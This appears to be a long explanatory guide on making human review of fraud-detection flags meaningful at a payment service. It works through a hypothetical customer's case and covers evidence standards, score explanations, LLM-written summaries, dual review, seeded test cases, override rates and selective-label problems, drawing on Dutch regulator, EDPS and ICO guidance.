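Among flagged accounts, the odds of fraud start at 1,600 to 4,990, or about 0.32 to 1. To bring them to 2 to 1, the reviewer needs evidence that is about six times as common among fraudulent accounts as among honest ones. With some invented shares, three possible facts would have these effects:

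| What the reviewer learns | Share of fraudulent accounts | Share of honest accounts | Probability of fraud afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | – | 24% |
| The customer sends a convincing invoice | 5% | 50% | 3% |
| The customer has no convincing invoice | 95% | 50% | 38% |
| Another bank reports the deposit as stolen | 30% | 0.3% | 97% |

An invoice is almost enough to clear a customer. But many honest people arrange jobs by phone and keep poor records, so a missing invoice is weak grounds for suspension. A reviewer who treats it as proof of fraud will suspend many honest customers.

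Ana's score of 0.93 gives her a starting probability of about 2.6%, lower than the average flagged customer's. Even the bank's report would raise this only to about 73%, just above the standard. She might be a mule, or a dishonest customer might have paid her with stolen money. In such a case, the reviewer should hold the deposit and keep asking questions before considering a suspension.

Reviewers can't estimate these shares from one case, so the service would have to estimate them from past cases with reliable outcomes and turn them into guidance. The estimates will be rough, but they can still correct mistakes such as suspending people for missing paperwork.

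A written standard also helps reviewers disagree with an algorithm's score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that people may doubt their own judgment when it conflicts with an algorithm's output, because the algorithm produces a precise number while human judgment can be hard to put into words. A reviewer who can write that the evidence does not meet the standard has a better reason to reject a score of 0.93 than one who can write only that the customer seems honest.

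A firm standard of evidence for suspension will release some criminals' accounts. If the service releases too many, it can look for better evidence or keep a low cap on transfers for a day. Money laundering rules may also require it to hold some of the money, even when the evidence is too weak to suspend the account.

### What explanations of the score do

Many fraud systems show reviewers which factors raised a score, in the hope that they will notice when the model is wrong. The best evidence on whether this works would come from fraud analysts doing their normal work. *How can I choose an explainer?*, a 2021 paper by Jesus, Belém and colleagues at the fraud detection company Feedzai, comes closest. It reports a small experiment with fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding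 the model's score made them less accurate, and adding explanations as well recovered only some of the loss.

This result would strongly support showing the facts first, but it may not hold generally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, including some of the original researchers, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They reached very different conclusions and found no clear benefit from the explanations.

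*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment on why explanations might mislead people. The 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI system gave its own answer, and about half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced that answer. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

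Across the 12 tasks, participants on average abandoned about one correct answer to follow the AI's mistake and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers by following its good advice. They had formed their own judgment before they switched, so a first judgment does not guarantee that people will resist bad advice. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step, so it does not show how much a first judgment helps.

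Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Seeing the AI as transparent was directly linked to fewer harmful changes of mind. But people who saw it that way also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were linked to more harmful changes. This indirect effect was larger than the direct one. A fraud reviewer who reads that "new device" and "rapid onward payment" raised Ana's score might likewise feel that they understand the system and check her case less carefully.

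Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI transparent or competent, so other differences between participants could explain part of these links. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The results do not show that explanations make reviewers worse overall.

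Other evidence on whether explanations help is also mixed. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. It also cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance, especially when the task was hard and the explanation simple.

An explanation of a score shows the reviewer what influenced the model, which is different from evidence that Ana committed fraud. The safest design shows these factors after the reviewer's provisional judgment, as a list of things to check. "New device" should prompt the reviewer to find out whether Ana bought a phone. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests sometimes giving reviewers a specific risk to investigate instead of a general score. A label such as "possible mule account" gives them something to test, which a score of 0.93 doesn't, but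 the label can also anchor their judgment, so it should come after the facts.

### Summaries written by language models

Reading a year of payments takes time, so a firm will be tempted to let a language model summarise them. If a summary saved five minutes per case, Ana's service would save about 550 hours a month, the work of roughly four reviewers.

A score is easy to hide until step 3, but a summary is harder to handle because its wording can reveal a verdict. "Rapid pass-through of funds" and "paid a supplier for materials" could both describe Ana's €3,500 payment, but each will give the reviewer a very different impression of her. The summary also determines which facts the reviewer sees, and there may be very few if the model stops searching early, as Meta's agent often did.

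Some selection is unavoidable, and showing the raw file instead can overwhelm people with too much data. The Dutch draft covers scores more fully than text, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations responding to the draft were unsure how to handle outputs such as texts and images.

A service that uses summaries could reduce the risk in several ways:

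- The model writes the summary without seeing the fraud score.
- Each statement links to the payment or message it describes, and the reviewer opens those records before suspending anyone.
- The summary lists what the model did not check, such as invoices or earlier calls from the customer.
- The model searches for evidence of innocence as thoroughly as for evidence of fraud.

The third point follows an argument by Matschak and colleagues that when an AI system carries out several steps, people need to see the intermediate steps and the uncertainty that builds up. Their experiment involved single recommendations, and Benk and Miller's puzzles had no summaries, so applying their findings to fraud summaries is an inference. Links to records won't help much if a reviewer has two minutes and never opens them.

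### When two reviewers must agree

Before a suspension, the service could require two reviewers to agree. Suppose each of them, working alone, wrongly confirms 10% of the flags on honest customers. If they judge independently, both make this mistake in 1% of cases (0.10 × 0.10). If the second simply follows the first half the time, the figure is 5.5%:

0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055

The second reviewer then removes less than half of the wrongful suspensions, when an independent one would have removed 90% of them.

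The rule also lets more criminals go, because one doubtful reviewer is enough to release an account. If each reviewer misses 10% of frauds, two independent reviewers both catch 81%, so 19% escape. The table applies these rates to the flags at Ana's service, with the same losses of €2,000 and €1,000 as before:

| Rule | Honest customers suspended (of 4,990) | Frauds released (of 1,600) | Monthly cost of errors |
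|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 499 | 160 | €1.16 million |
| Two independent reviewers | 50 | 304 | €0.40 million |
| Two reviewers, the second copying half the time | 274 | 232 | €0.78 million |

Two reviewers are better here even if the second often copies the first, but this depends on the losses. With independent reviewers, the advantage disappears if a missed fraud costs more than about €6,200. A missed fraud could easily cost more than that at a service that handles house purchases, which might do better with one very thorough reviewer.

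The EDPS describes two ways to organise this "four-eyes" check. In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, both judge the case without knowing what the other thinks, which encourages independence but takes more work. At Ana's service, the second reviewer in a sequential check would see only the accounts the first wanted to suspend, which is 1,939 a month. In a parallel check, the second reviewer would see all 6,590 accounts.

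A compromise is to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer and mix the proposed suspensions with an equal number of cases that the first reviewer released. The second reviewer then can't guess the verdict from being sent the case. This takes about 970 hours a month, compared with roughly 1,650 for the full parallel check.

Two reviewers who rely on the same poor evidence are not independent, even if the second can't see the first's verdict. Suppose that in 5% of honest cases the summary leaves out the one fact that would clear the customer, so every reviewer gets the case wrong. If each reviewer is wrong in 10% of honest cases overall, and their other errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 5.3% of these cases. That is almost as often as if the second reviewer copied the first half the time. The second reviewer should therefore work from the original records or be the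 one who phones the customer.

### Time, authority and training

A reviewer needs time to follow these steps. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declines to name an ideal review time because it depends on the decision and its consequences. It suggests running trials before the system goes into use to measure how long reviewers need. If the trials at Ana's service show that a proper review takes 15 minutes, managers should plan for 24 cases in a six-hour day and treat 200 cases a day as a sign that nobody is following the procedure.

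The system can block the "suspend" button until the reviewer has opened the payment records and written down both a fraudulent and an innocent explanation for the activity. This works better than a minimum review time, which a reviewer can meet by leaving the case open and answering emails. Reviewers can still paste the same sentence into every case, but managers will notice that more easily than a lack of thought. Releasing an account should also require a short reason, but no more work than suspending it, so that reviewers don't favor either choice just to finish a shift sooner.

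Daily quotas undermine careful review. The Dutch authority warns that targets may leave reviewers without enough time, or make them unwilling to use the time they have. The service should not pay bonuses for closed cases or for suspensions. It also should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by releasing accounts at random.

Reviewers need the practical means to override a system as well as permission to do so. In one of the authority's examples, a manager sees that a monitoring system has linked an alert to the wrong employee, but has never been told how to correct it. Fear can also stop reviewers from overriding a system. Advisers in Poland rarely corrected the results of an algorithm for sorting job seekers. When it was introduced, the staff handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer reportedly warned advisers that the ministry would check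 their corrections and that they would have to explain them.

The authority says reviewers should be free to go against the algorithm without being punished for mistakes, while the firm still checks the quality of their work. These aims can conflict because reviewers may see a quality check as a threat. Ana's service could reduce the conflict by recording confirmations and releases in the same way and checking equal numbers of each. It should also judge reviewers on whether they followed the steps and weighed the evidence, even when a well-reasoned release turns out to be wrong or a suspension made without opening the file happens to stop a real criminal.

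Training can help to a limited extent. The authority wants reviewers to know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, which groups it may flag more often and how its output changes when the data change. It warns against presenting the algorithm as infallible or teaching reviewers to favour the firm's interests. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers cases where the system failed, because research suggests that experiencing failures first-hand during training can reduce automation bias. Just telling people about errors seems less effective, judging by the flight experiment with students. New reviewers at Ana's service could spend a day deciding old cases, including some where a high score proved wrong, and learn the true outcome after each decision.

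### What the Dutch regulator and the EDPS recommend

The final Dutch guidance appeared on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). It keeps the draft's four heads, although the authority revised the text after consultation and some details may differ. The middle column below follows the March draft:

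| Head | What the firm should do | Example at Ana's service |
|---|---|---|
| People | Let reviewers consider facts that the algorithm cannot process, and make sure they understand how it works | A reviewer may accept an invoice although the model has no field for one |
| Technology and design | Show data in context and in neutral colours, and let reviewers correct errors | The score appears in grey, and a reviewer can correct a payee's category |
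| Process | Put the review where it can change the outcome, and give reviewers time, authority and support | The review takes place during the hold, and reviewers can ask a colleague about a hard case |
| Governance | Write the policy down, involve reviewers in the design, and test and monitor the process | Reviewers try out the screen on old cases before the service adopts it |

In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority describes the guidance as practical help for organisations that want to set up human intervention, although Digital Policy Alert writes that it "requires" and "mandates" these measures. A firm can skip an item without automatically breaking the law, and adopting every item doesn't prove that its review is meaningful. The draft says it is not a checklist and warns that firms can become so absorbed in these details that they overlook a bigger problem, such as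 a decision that is unethical however carefully a person reviews it.

The EDPS, whose paper is also not a legal interpretation, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition is the hardest to design for, because a reviewer with 15 minutes, a clear screen and full authority may still see the job as protecting the company from fraud losses. The EDPS's remedies include clear roles, ethical training, a workplace that takes fundamental rights seriously, stable contracts, fair wages and reasonable hours. Stable contracts matter because a temporary worker hoping for renewal may hesitate to contradict a system that managers have paid for.

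The EDPS notes that many scholars prefer models simple enough for people to understand, such as a short set of rules, when the stakes are high. A reviewer can check "flagged because more than 80% of a new payment left within an hour" much more easily than a score built from hundreds of inputs. But simpler models are often less accurate, which in fraud detection could mean more false flags on honest customers. Ana might be better off with a complex model that never flagged her than with a simple one whose mistake a reviewer could understand. A firm should compare the two by how many honest people lose their accounts after review.

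The EDPS also recommends regular external audits, short attention checks for reviewers, and limited terms or rotation for people in oversight roles. It wants firms to use feedback from the people affected, who may notice faults that reviewers can't see. If several decorators complained that their deposits had been held, the service could add that payment pattern to its reviewers' guidance before more decorators lost access to their money.

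The Dutch regulator has already applied its guidance to the Dutch tax authority. In the annexes to a letter of 8 August 2025, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025*, it examined more than 100 tools the tax authority uses to select cases for extra attention. The tax authority reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%. The regulator told it to assess whether the intervention was meaningful, rather than accepting the first figure as proof of protection, and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

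## Testing whether the review works

Ana's service could show a regulator a log of last month's 6,590 flags, each with a reviewer's name, a time and a decision. The log would prove that reviewers had clicked a button, but not that they had considered each case. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden risks in AI systems, warns of "fictional human oversight", which keeps the appearance of human control while weakening the control itself.

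Checklists have much the same weakness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare them with experiments that test whether reviewers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that reviewers have had training and have an override button, but not whether they use it well. Experiments can test this, but they are expensive, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment where a checklist leaves doubt. That will nearly always be the case for a review that can cut people off from their income.

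### The override rate to expect

The service can easily count how often reviewers override the system, meaning here that they release an account it proposed to suspend. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats this count as a starting point for further investigation. To judge whether the rate is too low, the service needs to know what good reviewers would produce:

override rate = (1 − precision) × share of honest accounts cleared + precision × share of fraudulent accounts cleared

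At Ana's service, 24% of flagged accounts are fraudulent. Careful reviewers who clear 90% of the honest flagged accounts and 10% of the fraudulent ones release 4,491 honest customers and 160 fraudsters, so they override about 71% of flags. Reviewers who clear only 5% of the honest accounts and none of the fraudulent ones override about 4%.

An override rate of 4% at this service would therefore be a serious warning sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, likewise says that anyone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

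But 71% would be a bad target for other firms, or even for the same firm in another month. The table shows what the same careful reviewers would do as precision changes:

| Situation | Precision | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | 8% | 83% |
| Fraud falls to 0.1% of accounts | 14% | 79% |
| Usual month | 24% | 71% |
| Stricter threshold | 55% | 46% |
| Fraud rises to 1% of accounts | 62% | 41% |
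| Much better model | 90% | 18% |

If the rate fell from 71% to 41% because there was more fraud to confirm, a manager might wrongly suspect the reviewers of giving up.

A high override rate can also come from carelessness. A team that released 71% of flags at random would match the careful team's override rate, but it would release about 1,130 fraudsters instead of 160 and suspend about 1,470 honest customers instead of 499. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about correction rates in general and recommends reading individual cases as well.

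The consent order from New York's financial regulator, NYDFS (2023), describes how growth had overwhelmed the compliance system at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to JD Supra, the backlog of unreviewed alerts passed 100,000 in late 2021, and Coinbase allegedly hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" it. Three contractors cleared about 73,000 alerts, which would have looked very productive in a log of cleared alerts. But when an audit firm checked their work, more than half of it failed, and one contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled. White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million* adds that the contractors had too little training and that Coinbase had no adequate system for auditing their work. A failed quality check doesn't prove that an alert involved crime, so these figures don't show how many criminals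 got through.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, placed unannounced in a reviewer's queue. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends repeated tests with deliberately misleading data or outputs, and the ICO's *Human review*, guidance for people who audit AI systems, lists a similar "mystery shopping" exercise as an option. Ana's service could run the test like this:

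1. Investigators choose closed cases whose true answer they know from evidence outside the score, such as an invoice that a supplier confirmed or a mule's guilty plea. They change the names, dates and amounts.
2. Two experienced colleagues who don't know the answer check that the file contains enough evidence to reach it.
3. Each case enters the queue with a score and a flag, like any other. If the reviewer phones the customer, a colleague plays that part.
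4. The reviewer decides. Software records the decision but does not carry it out.
5. Managers count the honest cases cleared and the fraudulent cases confirmed, and later tell the reviewer the right answers.

The test needs both honest and fraudulent cases, because a team could clear every honest one by releasing every account. A set of 200 honest cases and 64 fraudulent ones would match the mix in the normal queue. At 15 minutes each, the 264 cases would take about 66 hours, half of one reviewer's working month.

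Suppose reviewers clear 100 of the 200 honest cases. The 95% interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests, is:

0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 200) = 0.50 ± 0.07

The team's true rate is therefore probably between 43% and 57%. Halving this uncertainty would take 800 honest cases. The result is precise enough to show that the team is far from 90%, but not to measure individual reviewers well. With 12 or 13 reviewers, each gets about 16 honest cases, so the margin of error for one person is about 25 points either way.

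Airports run seeded tests on a much larger scale. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' real bags and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the officers. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that seeded tests can predict performance on real cases.

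The airport data also show how such tests can mislead. Officers found more of the projected items than of the smuggled ones, perhaps because some projections look artificial. A fraud team that clears 90% of seeded honest cases may likewise do worse with real customers, whose files are messier. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had become more skilled or had started to recognise the images. The test also became worse at distinguishing between officers once most of them scored above 90%, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

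An officer needed about 100 tests for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. That is enough for a rough comparison. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average, if the score can affect someone's job. At 16 honest cases a month, a fraud reviewer would reach 100 tests in about six months and 214 in a little over a year. The numbers for fraud review could be quite different, but a manager should not discipline anyone over a single month's result.

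Fraud teams cannot copy the airport test directly, because it measured only missed threats, and the error that matters most for Ana is a false alarm. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, though airports can measure them by showing prepared images of harmless bags.

Seeded cases can also show when reviewers start to tire. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which airport officers' detection of projected items began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Ana's service should spread its seeded cases across the whole shift.

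### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second person judges a real case without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests something close to this, regularly giving reviewers a decision to make entirely without the algorithm. The steps are:

1. Draw closed cases at random from both suspensions and releases.
2. Remove the score, the model's explanation and the first reviewer's notes, and mix in some accounts that the system never flagged.
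3. Give the second reviewer the same records and the same 15 minutes.
4. Compare the two decisions, and have a third person investigate the disagreements.

If the second reviewers would have released 80 of 200 suspended accounts, the score may have influenced the first reviewers. The second reviewers may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a test. The service can separate the two effects by showing the score in a random half of the re-reviews. If reviewers release 40% of the accounts without the score but only 15% with it, the score is very probably changing their decisions.

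Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two reviewers who each confirm 95% of flags at random will agree about 90% of the time.

### Investigating a random sample of flags

The most informative test is to find out whether a sample of real flags was correct. The service draws 200 flags at random before anyone has reviewed them. Reviewers decide these cases as usual, and a separate team investigates every case, whatever the reviewers decide. The investigators phone the customers, ask for documents, contact the other banks and wait several weeks for reports of stolen money.

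At the service's usual precision, the sample would contain about 49 fraudulent accounts and 151 honest ones. If reviewers had cleared half of the honest customers, the margin of error on that share would be about eight percentage points. At three hours per case, the work would take four or five people a month. That time would come from the analysts who handle ordinary cases, as Deng points out about audits of automated decisions.

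Some cases will remain unresolved, and leaving them out could bias the result. Suppose investigators find 41 frauds and 129 honest accounts but cannot settle the other 30. Precision could then be anywhere from about 21% (if all 30 are honest) to 36% (if all 30 are fraudulent). The service should report that range.

The same method works poorly for accounts that the system did not flag. Only 400 of those 993,410 accounts are fraudulent, so investigators would have to check about 2,500 to find one. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) argues that choosing every investigation at random is impractical for a working fraud system, because investigators can contact only a few cardholders a day. Checking a small random sample alongside the ordinary work is much more practical.

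Checking a sample of reviewed cases is different from the spot checks that the ICO rejects as a substitute for review, because a person still decides all 6,590 cases.

### What ordinary records hide

A service's own history cannot fully replace these tests, because suspending an account usually also stops the activity that would have shown whether the holder was a criminal. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases. If the service releases a fraudster, a later theft may expose the mistake, but once Ana is suspended, she cannot show that she would have kept paying for paint.

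Many firms fill this gap by treating the reviewer's decision as the correct answer. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a common practice of taking cases classified as fraud and, without verifying them, using them as examples of fraud to train later models. The severe reviewers, for example, suspend all 1,600 fraudulent accounts and about 4,740 honest ones. If the service counts every suspension as fraud, it records 6,340 frauds among 6,590 flags and concludes that the model is right 96% of the time, when the true figure is 24%.

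Appeals correct only part of this. With the rates assumed earlier, 30% of those honest customers appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, so about 1,140 get their accounts back. The recorded precision is still 79%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. It recommends testing whether people can use the appeal process and whether someone other than the original decision-maker re-examines the case.

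Statistical corrections often cannot repair the records afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that standard methods can fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. The data may also omit something that influenced it, such as what a reviewer heard on the phone. For problems of this kind, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers without further assumptions.

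*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always investigates only the highest-scoring claims may never learn about other types of fraud. Random investigations are the most direct remedy, because the selection doesn't depend on the score or a reviewer's judgment.

The service should also record verified outcomes separately from reviewers' opinions. It could label each closed case "fraud confirmed by outside evidence", "honest, confirmed by outside evidence" or "unknown", and train new models without treating the unknown cases as fraud.

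### Results by customer group and by reviewer

A good average can hide bad results for some customers. Suppose 990 of the 4,990 wrongly flagged customers have recently moved to the country. If reviewers clear only 60% of these newcomers but 90% of the others, they still clear 84% overall.

*Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024) found that removing attributes such as gender from synthetic fraud data did not reduce bias in the models, probably because other data were correlated with those attributes. A firm that deletes these attributes everywhere may also be unable to measure the bias. Where the law allows, a firm could instead keep them in a separate dataset that only the testing team can use.

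The margin of error is larger for small groups. If newcomers account for 40 of the 200 seeded honest cases, the margin for them is about 15 percentage points. The service can learn more from each case by making two versions of the file that differ only in a detail such as the customer's name or birthplace, and giving them to different reviewers at random. If reviewers suspend the account more often when the file has a foreign name, the payments cannot explain the difference.

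Alves and colleagues suggest assigning some cases at random to compare analysts fairly. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explores another advantage of doing so: one reviewer may release an account that another would have suspended, which makes it possible to see whether fraud follows. Suppose two reviewers each get 500 similar flags. The strict one releases 200 accounts, of which 10 later prove fraudulent. The lenient one releases 350, of which 20 do. The lenient reviewer's extra 150 releases included only about 10 known frauds, so most of the strict reviewer's extra suspensions were probably wrong. This comparison works only if fraud on released accounts is later discovered.

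### What to record for each case

The ICO expects firms to log reviewers' decisions, including overrides and the reasons for them. Reasons for confirming a flag are just as important, because wrongful suspensions are confirmations. A useful record for Ana's case would include:

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Documents opened and calls made | Whether the reviewer saw more than the score |
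| Time spent working on the file | Whether 15 minutes is realistic |
| Provisional judgment, before the score appears | What the reviewer made of the facts alone |
| Final judgment and reasons | Whether the evidence met the written standard |
| Score, threshold and model version | Whether results changed after an update |
| Later outcome and its source | Whether anyone verified the answer |

Reviewers' judgments before and after seeing the score are most useful when compared. If reviewers change 300 decisions from "release" to "suspend" after seeing the score, and only 20 the other way, the service should find out how many of the 300 changes were right.

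None of these records proves that a reviewer thought about the case, since people can open a document without reading it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that close monitoring may also make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, and says that how a firm monitors them and explains the monitoring can help prevent this. The service should tell reviewers that it includes test cases, but not which ones, and explain what it records and how it will use the results.

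### After a failed test

The service should choose its pass mark before it sees the results. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, firms can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight.

The losses used earlier suggest a minimum. Leaving every flagged account open would cost €1.6 million a month. With reviewers who release 10% of fraudsters and clear a share *s* of honest customers, the monthly cost is:

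4,990 × (1 − *s*) × €2,000 + 160 × €1,000

This is below €1.6 million only if *s* is above about 86%. A team that clears half of the honest customers does much better than software alone, but its mistakes cost about €5.2 million, more than three times as much as never suspending anyone because of a flag.

Reviewers would need to clear about 180 of the 200 seeded honest cases for the service to be reasonably confident that their true success rate exceeds 86%. A team with a true rate of 90% would miss that target nearly half the time by chance, so the service should run a larger test after a narrow failure. Until it has results, the service should follow *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents, and openly state any assumption about the reviewers' success rate.

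The right response to a clear failure depends on what went wrong:

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Many errors and very short reviews | Too little time | Hire reviewers or raise the threshold |
| Far fewer errors when the score is hidden | Anchoring | Show the score later or not at all |
| Good results on seeded cases, poor ones in full investigations | Real files lack the facts that would clear people | Contact customers before deciding |
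| Honest customers cleared, but many frauds released | Careless release or too strict a standard | Check the reasons for releases |
| One reviewer far below the rest | Training, or a harder workload | Retrain, and have someone else recheck recent cases |

Raising the threshold quickly reduces wrongful suspensions because the model flags fewer honest customers. At the higher threshold, reviewers who clear only half of the honest customers flagged would wrongly suspend 499 people a month, as many as the careful team does at the usual threshold. But the model would miss another 400 frauds, and the reviewers would be no better at recognizing honest customers.

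If the team is far below the pass mark, the service should stop suspending accounts based on flags until the team passes a new test. It can still place short holds on suspicious payments, and suspend an account when separate evidence, such as another bank's report of stolen money, meets its written standard. The ICO's guidance suggests having a fallback, including manual reviews when automated decisions fall below acceptable levels. Manual review by the same team will not help if that review is what failed, so the service may need experienced investigators from another team.

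If reviewers have been clearing only half of the honest customers for three months, about 7,500 people may have wrongly lost their accounts. Investigators should reopen the suspensions from that period without waiting for appeals, starting with accounts that received wages or business income.
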